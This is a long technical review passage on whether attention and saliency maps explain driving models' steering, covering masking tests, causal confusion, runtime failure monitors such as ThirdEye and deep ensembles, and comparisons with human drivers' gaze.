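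Shifting the salient area changed the steering in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole picture. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect. The team published the results as a graph without stating the slopes, so there is no exact figure for the salient area's share of the response.

This is good evidence that the salient regions together control most of PilotNet's steering. It would be stronger if Bojarski and colleagues had reported how much of the image the enlarged regions covered, since moving most of a picture will change the steering regardless of which regions the map highlights. Shifting an equally large area chosen at random would have shown whether size alone explained the effect. *PerturbationDrive* (2026), a framework for testing driver-assistance systems, allows a similar control by letting testers add noise or blur to the most salient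 pixels, the least salient ones or the same number chosen at random.

The PilotNet test also moved all the salient objects at once, so it does not separate the influence of a lane line from that of a parked car. Causal filtering does, but it has other problems.

### Networks react to the black patch itself

A convolutional network cannot process an image with a hole in it, so an experimenter who removes an object has to fill the hole with something. A driving model's training images probably never included a black polygon on the road, so the model may respond to the polygon instead of to the object's absence.

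Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured this effect in networks that classify photographs. As they blacked out small square patches, a convolutional network increasingly chose classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Its answers changed quickly even when they removed the least important patches first. They also used black patches to compare four explanations of the network's predictions, one of them random. Removing the highest-ranked regions changed the predictions at about the same rate for all four, so the test could not distinguish a real explanation from a random one.

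Kim and Canny also used a convolutional network, so the masking itself may have caused the effect of some patches they kept. We can be more confident that the patches they deleted were irrelevant, because if even a black shape didn't change the network's output, the network probably wasn't using what the shape covered. If this were the only bias, 62% would be an underestimate of the share of irrelevant patches.

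Jain and colleagues found two remedies. One is to train the network on images with half of their patches removed at random, so that gaps become familiar. But this produces a new network, which may use different cues from the one whose steering needs explaining. The other remedy, available only for transformers, is to leave out the tokens for a region. The transformer they tested mostly kept its original answer even when large parts of the image were missing.

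### Redundant cues hide each other

Masking one region at a time also misses influence when two regions provide the same information. On a road with a line on each side, a network may be able to steer by either line. Suppose masking the left line changes the command by 0.2 degrees, masking the right line changes it by 0.3, and masking both changes it by 3.5. With a threshold of 0.5 degrees, causal filtering would delete both lines from the map, although together they determine most of the command.

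*Explaining by Removing* (2020) makes this criticism of one-at-a-time methods in general. *TempShap* (2026) tested leave-one-out on a forecasting model that received two equally noisy copies of the signal it needed. Leave-one-out credited the pair with only about half of its joint value, because the model could still use one copy when the other was removed.

The usual remedy is the Shapley value, which averages a region's effect over every order in which the regions could be removed. If the left line is removed first, it accounts for 0.2 degrees and the right line for the other 3.3. If the right line is removed first, it accounts for 0.3 and the left for 3.2. The averages are 1.7 degrees for the left line and 1.8 for the right, which add up to the full 3.5. Calculating the value exactly requires running the network on every combination of masked regions. For ten regions, that takes 1,024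 runs per frame, compared with eleven for leave-one-out.

Kim and Bansal show what redundancy can look like in a driving model. When they deleted the vehicles ahead from one scene, the planner's attention moved to a stop sign. When they changed a red light to green in another, attention moved to the vehicles ahead. A car with two reasons to stop may keep stopping when one disappears. Redundancy therefore biases causal filtering in the opposite direction from black patches, so the true share of irrelevant patches in Kim and Canny's maps could be higher or lower than 62%.

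### A real influence can still be the wrong one

Even a perfect masking experiment shows only what the model relies on, which may not be what the human driver was responding to. A model that learns by imitation can pick up any cue that tends to accompany the driver's action, which researchers call causal confusion.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate it with a camera that films both the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A model trained on this video can learn to brake when the light is on, and it will score well on recorded driving because the light and the braking always coincide. On the road it does not brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after the car has started braking. Masking the light would change the model's output a great deal, so causal filtering would rightly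 keep it on the map. The map would be faithful and the model would still be dangerous.

One symptom of causal confusion is that a model drives worse when it receives more information. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained two versions of a driving model in a realistic video game. The version that also received the car's past positions predicted recorded driving better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 against 0.99. But when it drove, it covered about half the distance the other version did and had roughly twice as many interventions and collisions, although the collision counts varied widely. This is probably because drivers usually keep doing what they were just doing, so copying the last action predicts the recording well. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat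 problem. Kim and Canny's recurrent network could have it too, since earlier frames also affect its steering.

Recent planners have a similar weakness. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) notes that models can get competitive driving scores using only the car's own motion and the navigation command. If a planner relies on this shortcut, masking any part of the image will barely change its output.

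More masking cannot resolve this. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) argues that when a misleading cue accompanies the right action in all the available data, no measure of the planner's sensitivity can distinguish the cue from a true cause. The proposed audit therefore uses outside knowledge from physics. It compares how much the planner relies on each item with how much that item should matter physically, and flags items that the planner relies on heavily but that should matter little.

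de Haan and colleagues use interaction to find the right cues. They train one network to act with any subset of its inputs switched off, and then find the best subset by letting the network act or by asking an expert what to do in selected situations. Other researchers change the training. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, add a module that corrects for the type of driving situation, while *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes a planner that analyses the scene before it receives the car's own motion.

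### The dispute over attention as explanation

The argument over whether attention explains a model's output began with language models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention weights with gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a tiny change in each word, and found that the two were often uncorrelated. They also found very different sets of attention weights that led to the same prediction, which suggests that the original weights were not the reason for it.

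In the four-region example of an attention layer, replacing the weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03 with 0.65, 0, 0.35 and 0 would leave the steering command the same but move the second-brightest patch from the left side of the image to the right.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that such a test has to take the whole model into account. A trained attention layer computes its weights from the input, so the existence of other weights that would give the same answer does not show that the layer would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models to produce alternative weights, which performed poorly in a simple diagnostic model. The learned weights evidently contained information about the task that the alternatives lacked. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that Jain and Wallace had not disproved that attention is useful for explanation, which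 is a weaker claim than saying that attention does provide an explanation.

As a preliminary test, Wiegreffe and Pinter also proposed giving every part of the input the same weight and checking whether the model does worse. If it does not, the task is poorly suited to looking for explanations in the weights. Kim and Canny's comparison with a recurrent network without attention is close to this test, because equal weights would only scale all the features by the same amount. Attention made almost no difference on two of Kim and Canny's three datasets but made a larger difference in Cultrera and colleagues' closed-loop tests, so there is more reason to expect their model's weights to be informative.

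The two sides disagree partly about what an explanation is for. *There is More to Attention* (2025) argues that an explanation can give users valuable insights without being strictly faithful. That may be true for a passenger who wants a general idea of what the car responds to, but someone investigating a crash needs to know what determined a particular command. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone with that aim should prefer attention to saliency methods, which are designed to measure the importance of inputs. Saliency methods need testing too, as PilotNet's map shows.

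### Attention compared with object removal in 80,000 scenes

The largest test in a driving model came out in November 2026. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, studied PlanT 2.0, a transformer that receives a map of the road and a list of nearby objects instead of camera images. They could therefore delete a car from the list without leaving a hole in a picture. In more than 80,000 simulated scenes, they removed each object in turn and computed its relevance:

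R = max(Δv / 2.0 m/s, Δp / 1.5 m)

Here Δv is the change in planned speed and Δp is the average distance between the old and new planned paths. An object is relevant if R is greater than 1. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez chose the two limits because just reordering the list can alter the plan by almost that much.

They then ranked the objects by attention and classified those above the first sharp drop in the ranking as relevant. Recall is the share of truly relevant objects that this method selects, and precision is the share of selected objects that are truly relevant. The table gives results for attention summed over all heads and layers. Each column uses the cut-off that gave the best overall value of that measure, so no single cut-off achieves all these figures.

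| Road | Recall, one relevant object | Recall, two relevant objects | Precision, one object selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single lane, straight | 98.3% | no such scenes | 27.9% |
| Several lanes, straight | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| Single lane, intersection | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Several lanes, intersection | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

Attention nearly always identified the relevant car on a single-lane road, but mainly because it tended to select the vehicle directly ahead whether or not that vehicle mattered. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that this tendency comes from training, since PlanT imitates a rule-based driver that sets its speed by the vehicle in front. At one intersection, attention selected a car ahead that was already leaving and missed the one about to cross the planner's path.

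Some of the low precision comes from the strict definition of relevance, which counts a car as irrelevant even if it makes the planner slow down by 1.5 metres per second. Removing objects one at a time also understates the relevance of redundant ones. Neither point explains why attention missed about half of the relevant objects in scenes with two, since each had a large effect on its own.

Attention from the last layer alone did worst on both measures. Porres and colleagues took their attention maps of CIL++ from the last layer, so this result is a reason to be cautious about such maps, although the two models have different inputs.

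### Where attention does track influence

Zhang and colleagues obtained a more favourable result with VLG-Drive, which plans from camera images. They took the 5% of image cells with the most attention and replaced their features with the average for the same camera. This moved the planned positions by 72 centimetres on average, compared with 7 centimetres for as many random cells and less than a millimetre for the 5% with the least attention. Replacing the cells along the car's future path moved the plan by 41 centimetres, compared with 4 centimetres for the same number of random cells.

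This test is better than the PilotNet experiment because it has a random control, but it used only 12 scenes. The comparison also somewhat favours attention, because replacing a feature that has almost no weight can hardly change a weighted sum. A cell's features can include information from elsewhere in the picture, so the test shows that the planner depended on those cells, but not that it depended on the objects visible there.

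The two studies are compatible. Zhang and colleagues replaced the most attended cells as a group, and a group can have a large effect even if many of its cells have none. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez checked the objects individually, which is closer to how people read a map when they conclude that the car slowed down for a particular cyclist.

Results from models that answer questions about images also vary. In *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026), masking the regions with the most attention cut accuracy from 83.8% to 36.5%, while random masking cut it only to 77.7%. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect of 8 to 11 percentage points when they masked the top 30% of patches. How sharply their models' attention was concentrated had practically no correlation with whether the answer was correct, so a sharply focused map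 is not evidence of a correct answer, even where the highlighted regions matter.

### Editing the camera image

The most natural way to test a camera-based model is to change one thing in the scene while keeping the picture realistic. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes early work in which removing objects changed a model's decision from "stop" to "go". Image-editing models have since allowed much more specific changes.

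In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) edited a planner's front camera image while keeping its route command and record of past motion the same. In one example, turning green traffic lights red changed the plan from driving on to a full stop. In another, adding a stop sign shortened the planned path. Masking could not have shown the first result, because a black patch hides the whole traffic light instead of changing only its colour. The researchers warn that an imperfect edit may also alter other parts of the image, so the planner could be responding to those changes instead.

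They also measured how much the image mattered overall by combining each of 9,000 images with different route commands and past motions. The image accounted for 14% of the variation in the planner's internal features on its own, and for another 19% in combination with the other inputs. The remaining two thirds came from the route and past motion alone. These shares depend on which commands and motions the researchers chose, but they show that a map of the image can leave out much of what determines a plan.

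In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) used realistic image edits to test written explanations. When a model named an object as the reason for its action, they erased that object from every camera view, along with its shadow and reflections. They discarded edits that left clues, such as the red glow of an erased car's tail lights.

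The three models tested stopped mentioning the erased object, so their explanations did depend on the image, but their planned paths did not always follow the new explanations. In one scene, the edit changed Alpamayo-1.5's explanation from moving right because of a stopped truck to moving left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed about the same. In unedited scenes where this model's explanation included a move to the left or right, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 cases, which is no better than chance. AutoVLA's path matched its explanation in this way in 187 of 202 cases on a different dataset.

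Studies disagree about whether Alpamayo-1.5's written explanations affect its path. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports no measurable change in the path when researchers inserted different explanations. Manalu and colleagues found that reversing the stated decision moved the path 0.64 metres more than rewording it did, about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. In both studies, the path depended far more on the model's other inputs than on its stated reasons.

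## Can attention maps reveal or predict a steering failure?

Attention maps can help an investigator work out why a car steered badly, but a map alone rarely establishes the cause. The maps can also give some warning of an upcoming failure. But when researchers compared several warning methods on the same simulated drives, the best one used no maps. It trains several copies of the driving network and raises an alarm when they disagree.

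An investigator diagnosing a failure can spend days rerunning the network on recorded images, but an alarm has to warn the driver within seconds. It also has to stay silent during ordinary driving, or the driver will learn to ignore it.

### Diagnosing a failure after it has happened

At some intersections, Kim and Bansal's attentional bottleneck put hardly any weight on the oncoming lanes, although a driver turning right should look both ways. They give two possible reasons. The planner may not have used the lanes, which would be a driving fault, or it may have used them without the map showing it, which would be a fault in the explanation.

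The planner could also have received the lane positions through the route that bypasses the attention layer. It receives information about other vehicles only through that layer, so a dark patch over an oncoming car would be stronger evidence of a missed cue than one over an empty lane.

Kim and Bansal judged the maps by what ought to matter at an intersection, but they do not say that the planned paths in these scenes were wrong. An investigator could test the explanations by adding a car to the oncoming lane and running the planner again. If the path changes to avoid the car, the planner responds to oncoming traffic, and a map that stays dark there is misleading. If the path still crosses in front of the car, the planner has a dangerous fault.

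Causal filtering would probably not find either fault, because it tests the bright regions of a map and rarely samples the dark ones. It can only remove regions that had no effect, so any region the map left out stays missing.

Bright patches are often more useful for diagnosis. If a car drifts off the road and the map is brightest on a shadow, the investigator can edit the image to test whether the shadow caused the drift. But a bright patch on the right object does not show that the steering is correct, because the model can give a cyclist a large weight and still steer too close.

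Despite these problems, the overwhelming majority of methods that produce explanations alongside a planner's or predictor's output rely on attention, according to the systematic review *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024). The review recommends looking at alternatives because attention-based explanations are unreliable.

### Predicting steering errors from saliency maps

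A runtime monitor is a program that watches a driving model and warns of failures. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Hecker, Dai and Van Gool, 2018) describes one that doesn't use attention maps. It uses recent camera frames, speeds and steering angles to predict whether the driving model will fail within the next two seconds. The model fails if its steering or speed differs from the human driver's by more than a set limit. The limits ranged from 5 degrees and 2 km/h to 10 degrees and 5 km/h.

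The team trained the driving model on one third of the data and the monitor on another third, because a model makes unrealistically few errors on its own training data. They used the last third to simulate a car that hands control to a person in the scenes with the highest predicted risk.

When the person drove 25% of the time, the monitor improved safety by 19% under the strictest limits and 154% under the loosest, compared with handing over at regular intervals. These percentages seem to compare the failures that remain. If so, regular handovers would leave 75% of the failures, and the monitor about 63% under the strictest limits and 30% under the loosest. Hecker and colleagues note that it is often hard to tell why the monitor classifies a scene as hazardous.

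In *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019) trained PilotNet on 54,000 frames, then trained a second network of the same design to predict PilotNet's steering error from its saliency map. They made the training maps with a deliberately undertrained PilotNet so that the second network had enough errors to learn from. They counted an error above five degrees as a failure and compared the saliency-map monitor with one that received the camera image. The table gives the share of failures each monitor caught.

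| Steering angle | From saliency maps | From camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30–60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60–90° | 68% | 68% |

The attention map reflects how the network responded to the road, although it contains no more information about the road itself than the image does. Including the network's response seems to have helped on gentle bends, where the map-based monitor caught more than twice as many failures as the image-based one. The two performed equally well at the largest angles, possibly because many of those errors happened at junctions. PilotNet received no navigation command, so it had no input indicating which way the driver was about to turn. A monitor can predict such errors just by recognising a junction, which it can do as easily from the image as from the map.

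Mohseni and colleagues do not report false alarms, which makes the percentages hard to interpret, since a monitor that always sounds an alarm would catch every failure. They suggest that their method outperforms that of Hecker and colleagues, but Hecker's study limited how often the monitor could call on the driver, and theirs did not. Their monitor also predicts the error for the current frame, so it gives no advance warning.

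### ThirdEye and its false alarms

*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) tested failure warnings in a simulator where the model drives and can leave the road. The driving network, DAVE-2 (an earlier name for PilotNet), has no attention layer. The paper's "attention maps" are saliency maps made with SmoothGrad, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the steering and averages the results over 20 noisy copies of the image.

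ThirdEye turns the maps into an alarm in four steps:

1. It gives each map a score. The options are the map's average brightness, the average change since the previous map, and the error an autoencoder makes in reproducing the map. An autoencoder is a network that compresses a picture into a few numbers and rebuilds it, which it does badly for unfamiliar pictures.
2. It takes the highest score in each window of about one second.
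3. It fits a statistical distribution to the scores from normal sunny driving and sets a threshold that 5% of them should exceed.
4. It raises an alarm when a new score is above the threshold.

The team's reasons for these scores do not entirely fit the method. The team expected average brightness to fall before a failure, but the method raises an alarm when the score rises. The printed formula for the change between maps also lets increases and decreases cancel, so a shift of attention from the lane to the trees could score zero. The code probably uses absolute values, since the distribution in the third step needs positive scores.

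The test set contained 349 failures. About a third came from driving in rain, fog, snow or darkness, which the network had not seen in training. The rest came from driving in sunshine with networks that the researchers had damaged on purpose, for example with mislabelled training data.

The score based on changes between maps caught 99% of the failures, and 44% of its alarms were correct. It caught nearly as many failures three seconds ahead as one second ahead. SelfOracle caught 86%, with 31% of its alarms correct. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) introduced SelfOracle, which monitors only the camera images. In the version tested here, an autoencoder tries to reproduce each image, and a large error suggests that the image is unlike those used to train both the autoencoder and the driving network.

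Stocco and colleagues combine precision P (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall R into one score that gives recall more weight:

F₃ = 10PR / (9P + R)

The reported average F₃ is 85% for ThirdEye and 57% for SelfOracle. SelfOracle's average looks too low. Its published F₃ in extreme weather is 33%, but its precision of 23% and recall of 87% give about 68%. With that correction, SelfOracle's average would be about 69%, and ThirdEye's lead would shrink from 28 points to about 16.

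False alarms are a bigger problem. If 5% of one-second windows trigger an alarm in normal driving, the driver gets about three false alarms a minute. The early PilotNet needed a human takeover roughly every five minutes on the road, so the driver would get about 15 false alarms for every takeover.

It is also unclear how well the alarm distinguishes a coming failure from unusual conditions. The team says it counted false alarms on normal sunny drives with an undamaged network, but it also says it measured precision in abnormal conditions. If it counted false alarms only on the sunny drives, a monitor that sounded continuously in snow would not be penalized for the long stretches when the car stayed on the road.

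### Why several networks give better warnings than one map

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared ThirdEye and SelfOracle with two ways of measuring a network's uncertainty. A deep ensemble consists of several networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points. Their steering commands tend to be similar on familiar roads and differ on unfamiliar ones, so the variance of the commands serves as the warning score. Monte Carlo dropout runs a single network many times on the same image, with different units randomly switched off each time, and measures how much the steering command varies.

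The researchers used the same kinds of drive as the ThirdEye study, and these included 265 failures. The table gives each monitor's averages, in per cent, over extreme weather, milder weather and damaged networks, using the monitor's best threshold.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F₃ | Recall 1 s before failure | Recall 3 s before failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 96 | 94 | 94 | 100 | 84 |
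| Ensemble of 10 | 79 | 96 | 92 | 100 | 88 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 78 | 94 | 90 | 100 | 84 |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 37 | 92 | 76 | 98 | 83 |
| SelfOracle | 60 | 79 | 75 | 94 | 64 |
| ThirdEye | 24 | 88 | 66 | 93 | 82 |

Even the smallest of these ensembles beat ThirdEye on every measure. The ensembles worked best with a threshold that only one in a thousand normal windows should exceed, or about one false alarm every 17 minutes. ThirdEye still worked best with the threshold that allows three false alarms a minute.

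The ensembles were also faster. Five networks running in parallel took 2.5 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor, while ThirdEye took about 105 times as long as the ensembles because it has to compute a new heat map for every frame.

ThirdEye scored below SelfOracle, reversing the 2022 result. Grewal and colleagues attribute the change to setting each window's length from the recording's actual frame rate instead of using a fixed 15 frames. ThirdEye still did better on damaged networks, where it caught 95% of the failures and SelfOracle caught 57%. When a badly trained network drives in sunshine, the camera images look ordinary until the car is nearly off the road, so a monitor that examines only images has little evidence of the coming failure. SelfOracle did better in weather that was missing from the network's training data, because the images were unusual.

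The results for ensembles are strong, but the smaller ensembles raised false alarms in extreme weather. Those with five and ten networks had a precision of only 42%, and only the ensemble of 50 reached 100%. These results don't match the paper's abstract, which says that ensembles detected most failures without any false alarms, even with few networks.

Grewal and colleagues also appear to have tested the ensembles indirectly. They trained the ensembles from scratch but took the failures from existing recordings of other networks' drives. The experiment therefore shows that healthy networks disagree about the views a failing car produces, which is useful for a monitor, but not how well an ensemble would anticipate its own mistakes while driving.

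### Monitors from 2025 and 2026

More recent work raises the standard for map-based monitors. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested whether a monitor needs access to a planner's internal features. The study used VAD, an end-to-end planner that outputs a path for the next three seconds, and counted a path as a failure if it averaged more than two metres from the human driver's.

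They scored each monitor by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5. A monitor trained on the internal features scored 0.868, while one that received just 24 numbers describing the car's motion, the navigation command and the planned path scored 0.924. Adding the internal features to those numbers brought no measurable improvement.

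A planned path carries information about its own distance from the human's path, so Advani and colleagues repeated the test with failures that depend on the surroundings. For contact with the edge of the road, the simple monitor scored 0.818 and the internal features scored 0.780. These are open-loop results for one planner, and they did not test attention maps. But attention maps also come from a model's internal state, so a monitor that uses them should have to beat the simple baseline. Mohseni and colleagues compared their maps only with camera images.

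The audit also found that a monitor can score highly just by recognising the type of road. For errors in the planned direction of travel, a monitor that received only the navigation command scored 0.795, because such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. Within sharp bends, every monitor performed close to chance. The map-based monitors need the same check, because detecting a bend gives the driver no new information.

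Other recent monitors work on modular systems. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) predicts collisions from the messages that the perception, prediction, planning and control modules exchange. With false alarms in 5% of frames, it caught up to 37.8 percentage points more of the dangerous frames than the best earlier method. Its median warning time was 4.2 seconds in one test setting and 2.8 seconds in the other. An end-to-end steering model has no such messages. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a monitor for perception components that also explains which operating conditions make them unreliable.

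Deep ensembles are the best-supported monitor for a lane-keeping network like PilotNet. For a planner that outputs a path, the low-compute monitor that uses the car's motion, the command and the path is the first to try. Attention maps may still help when the fault is in the network and the road looks normal, which is where ThirdEye did best.

### Can people use the maps to anticipate failures?

Mohseni et al. and Stocco et al. gave their maps to software rather than to drivers. Evidence that people can use heat maps to predict a network's behaviour comes mainly from image classification, where saliency maps have helped people guess how a network would label a new picture. Someone in a moving car has a harder task, because they have to notice within seconds that a map looks wrong while also watching the road.

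A convincing map may make people less careful. *Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025) cites findings that Grad-CAM, a common saliency method, sometimes highlights road edges that the driving model never used, which gives users a "false sense of security". A passenger who sees the lane lines highlighted will reasonably assume the car is following them.

Measuring trust alone would not reveal this problem. Jansen, Colley and colleagues had 50 people watch driving videos twice a day for three days. The videos showed how a car detects pedestrians and vehicles and predicts pedestrians' intentions. The researchers measured trust, perceived safety and mental workload. Such ratings can show whether a display reassures people, but trust is appropriate only if it is lower when the car is about to fail.

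To test this directly, researchers could show people driving clips with and without the map and ask whether the car is about to leave its lane. Each clip would stop a few seconds before either a failure or an uneventful stretch of road. If the map makes people more confident in the car's steering in both cases, it is harmful, even if they like it.

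## Do driving models attend to what human drivers look at?

Driving models' heat maps match drivers' gaze only loosely in the few cases researchers have checked. Networks trained without gaze data tend to highlight vehicles and traffic lights, which drivers also look at, but they also highlight places drivers seldom look. Training on human gaze makes the maps match it more closely and often improves the driving, although guiding the network to relevant objects by other means can help nearly as much.

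### How researchers record gaze

An eye tracker works out where a person is looking from the position of the pupils. The main gaze dataset recorded in real traffic is DR(eye)VE, which *Learning Where to Attend Like a Human Driver* (Palazzi, Solera and colleagues, 2016) describes as 74 five-minute drives by eight people. The drivers wore eye-tracking glasses while a roof camera filmed the road. Software transferred each gaze point to the roof camera's picture and smoothed the points over space and a short time. The resulting gaze map gives each pixel a probability of being within the driver's focus.

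Gaze recorded during real drives comes from only one driver per scene, because nobody can repeat a drive with the same traffic, and in most scenes very little happens. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2018) therefore recorded gaze in the laboratory for *Predicting Driver Attention in Critical Situations*. To build their dataset, BDD-A, they selected 1,232 dashcam clips of about ten seconds in which a driver braked in busy surroundings, and showed them to 45 people with driving experience. The viewers imagined that they were driving instructors and pressed a key whenever they would have warned the student. At least four people watched each clip, and each clip's attention map combines their gaze, so it can highlight a pedestrian and a traffic light at the same moment. DADA-2000 does the same for crashes, with 2,000 accident videos that 20 people watched on a screen.

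Gaze maps recorded in a laboratory differ from those recorded in the car. Xia and colleagues showed 200 clips from DR(eye)VE to laboratory viewers, whose gaze maps covered a larger share of the cars, pedestrians and cyclists than the original driver's did. Online judges who saw both maps chose the laboratory one in 71% of trials as closer to where a good driver would look.

But those judges were also watching a video. Kotseruba and Tsotsos cite a study in which people who controlled the car scanned the scene less, looked closer to the vehicle and reacted to hazards 1 to 1.5 seconds later than people who only watched. A laboratory map therefore shows what deserved attention better than it shows where a driver would have looked.

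### Where drivers look on straight roads and in bends

On straight roads, drivers look mostly at the vanishing point, where the edges of the road meet in the distance. Palazzi and colleagues found that their gaze concentrates there more as speed rises from under 10 to over 70 km/h. Drivers also look at vehicles, people, traffic lights and the edges of the road. Trees and buildings often fall inside the wider gaze area, usually because they are near something else the driver is looking at.

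In *Where We Look When We Steer* (1994), Michael Land and David Lee recorded drivers' gaze and steering together on winding roads. The drivers relied on the tangent point, the place on the inside edge of the bend that the line of sight just grazes. They looked for it one to two seconds before each bend and kept returning to it throughout the bend.

The tangent point is useful because its direction gives the curvature of the road. If the driver is a distance d from the inside edge and sees the tangent point at an angle θ from the car's heading, then

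1/r = (1 − cos θ) / d

A driver two metres from the inside edge of a bend with a radius of 200 metres sees the tangent point, where the line of sight just touches that edge, about 8 degrees from the direction of travel. The bend's curvature, 1/r, can be calculated from this angle and the driver's distance from the edge. PilotNet also outputs 1/r, so a steering network could reasonably use the same part of the picture.

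Comparisons between a steering model's attention and human gaze should use gaze recorded from people who were steering. Kotseruba and Tsotsos report that drivers steering through a bend look further ahead less often than passive viewers do, and concentrate on the areas they need for steering. The viewers in BDD-A and DADA-2000 did not steer, so their gaze is a poor standard for a steering model in a bend.

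### How to compare two maps

Researchers usually scale both maps so that their values add up to one, and then calculate one or more scores. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly the model's map m predicts the gaze map g:

KL = Σᵢ gᵢ log(gᵢ / mᵢ)

It is zero for identical maps and has no upper limit. Porres and colleagues used the same formula to train attention maps towards their object masks. Correlation measures whether the two maps rise and fall together:

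r = Σᵢ (gᵢ − ḡ)(mᵢ − m̄) / √( Σᵢ (gᵢ − ḡ)² · Σᵢ (mᵢ − m̄)² )

Here ḡ and m̄ are the average values of the two maps. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no linear relationship.

The two scores can disagree. In this invented example, the picture has four regions and two models each produce a map.

| | Car ahead | Pedestrian | Building | Sky | KL | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
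| Drivers' gaze | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | | |
| Model A | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| Model B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.93 |

Model A has the better correlation even though it gives the pedestrian almost no weight. Model B spreads its weight too widely but has the lower KL divergence, because KL divergence penalises a missed region much more than an unnecessary one. Pal, Mondal and Christensen (2019) point out this difference in *Looking at the right stuff* and consider a missed region the more serious error in driving.

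A third score, normalised scanpath saliency (NSS), measures how bright the model's map is at the places where people looked, in standard deviations above the map's average. A score of zero is no better than chance.

All these scores need a baseline because drivers look at the middle of the road so much of the time. Palazzi and colleagues averaged all the gaze maps in their training data into one fixed map and used it as the prediction for every new frame. Its correlation with the drivers' gaze was 0.48, compared with 0.55 for their trained network. In the frames where the driver was looking somewhere unusual, the correlations fell to 0.17 for the fixed map and 0.30 for the network.

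*Mind the Gap* (Ryu and Wallraven, 2026) found correlations of 0.71 to 0.75 between the gaze maps of people watching the same traffic clips. A model that reaches a correlation of 0.5 with human gaze on ordinary driving may have learned only that the road is usually in the middle of the image.

### Heat maps from driving networks compared with gaze

*Matching Representations of Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Eye Gaze for Human-Machine Interaction* (Hwu, Skorheim and colleagues, 2021) compares a driving network with the gaze of the eight DR(eye)VE drivers. Hwu and colleagues gave VGG16, a standard network for classifying photographs, a new last layer that outputs steering and speed. The dataset has no steering recordings, so they estimated both values from how the picture moved between frames.

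The network's heat maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, a saliency method that traces the output back through the network and divides it among the pixels. The network has no attention layer. Hwu and colleagues expected the maps to resemble gaze more closely as the network's task became more like the driver's. They tested this on 56,266 frames with three versions of the network and two other methods for comparison. The table gives median scores. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that do not overlap.

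| Source of the heat map | Cosine similarity | Ratio of attentive to inattentive driving | Rank score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple detector of unusual image patterns | 0.0062 | 0.96 | 1,222 |
| Network with random weights | 0.0091 | 0.95 | 1,023 |
| Network trained on photographs | 0.0111 | 0.97 | 802 |
| Network trained to drive | 0.0133 | 1.03 | 857 |
| DeepGaze II, built to predict gaze | 0.0133 | 0.93 | 1,578 |

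As predicted, cosine similarity between the maps and drivers' gaze rose as the source of the maps became more closely related to driving. The driving network was also the only source whose maps matched gaze better when the driver was attentive than when the driver was inattentive. It emphasised traffic lights and vehicles more than the network trained on photographs did.

The rank score does not support this conclusion. Hwu and colleagues label it a Spearman correlation, but it goes above 1, which a correlation cannot do, so their software must have calculated something else. The network with random weights also did better on this score than the one trained to drive. They suggest, plausibly, that a rank-based measure is poorly suited to their diffuse heat maps.

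The cosine values are also very small, even for a model built to predict gaze, and the study did not use a fixed average gaze map as a baseline. Its results are not enough to conclude that networks come to attend to what drivers look at as they learn to drive.

*AEGIS* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests this more directly because its network has an attention layer. The network controls the throttle and brake in CARLA while a separate program steers. It learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning), with rewards for reaching the goal and penalties for collisions. Without any gaze training, it produced attention maps that correlated with human attention at 0.24 when following a car and 0.18 when turning left. A version that had first learned to imitate people's use of the pedals reached 0.32 and 0.21.

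The comparison used predicted human gaze. Zhuang and colleagues had recorded 20 people driving with a virtual reality headset and trained a second network to predict their gaze. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.46 with the recorded gaze, so some of the mismatch could come from the gaze predictor.

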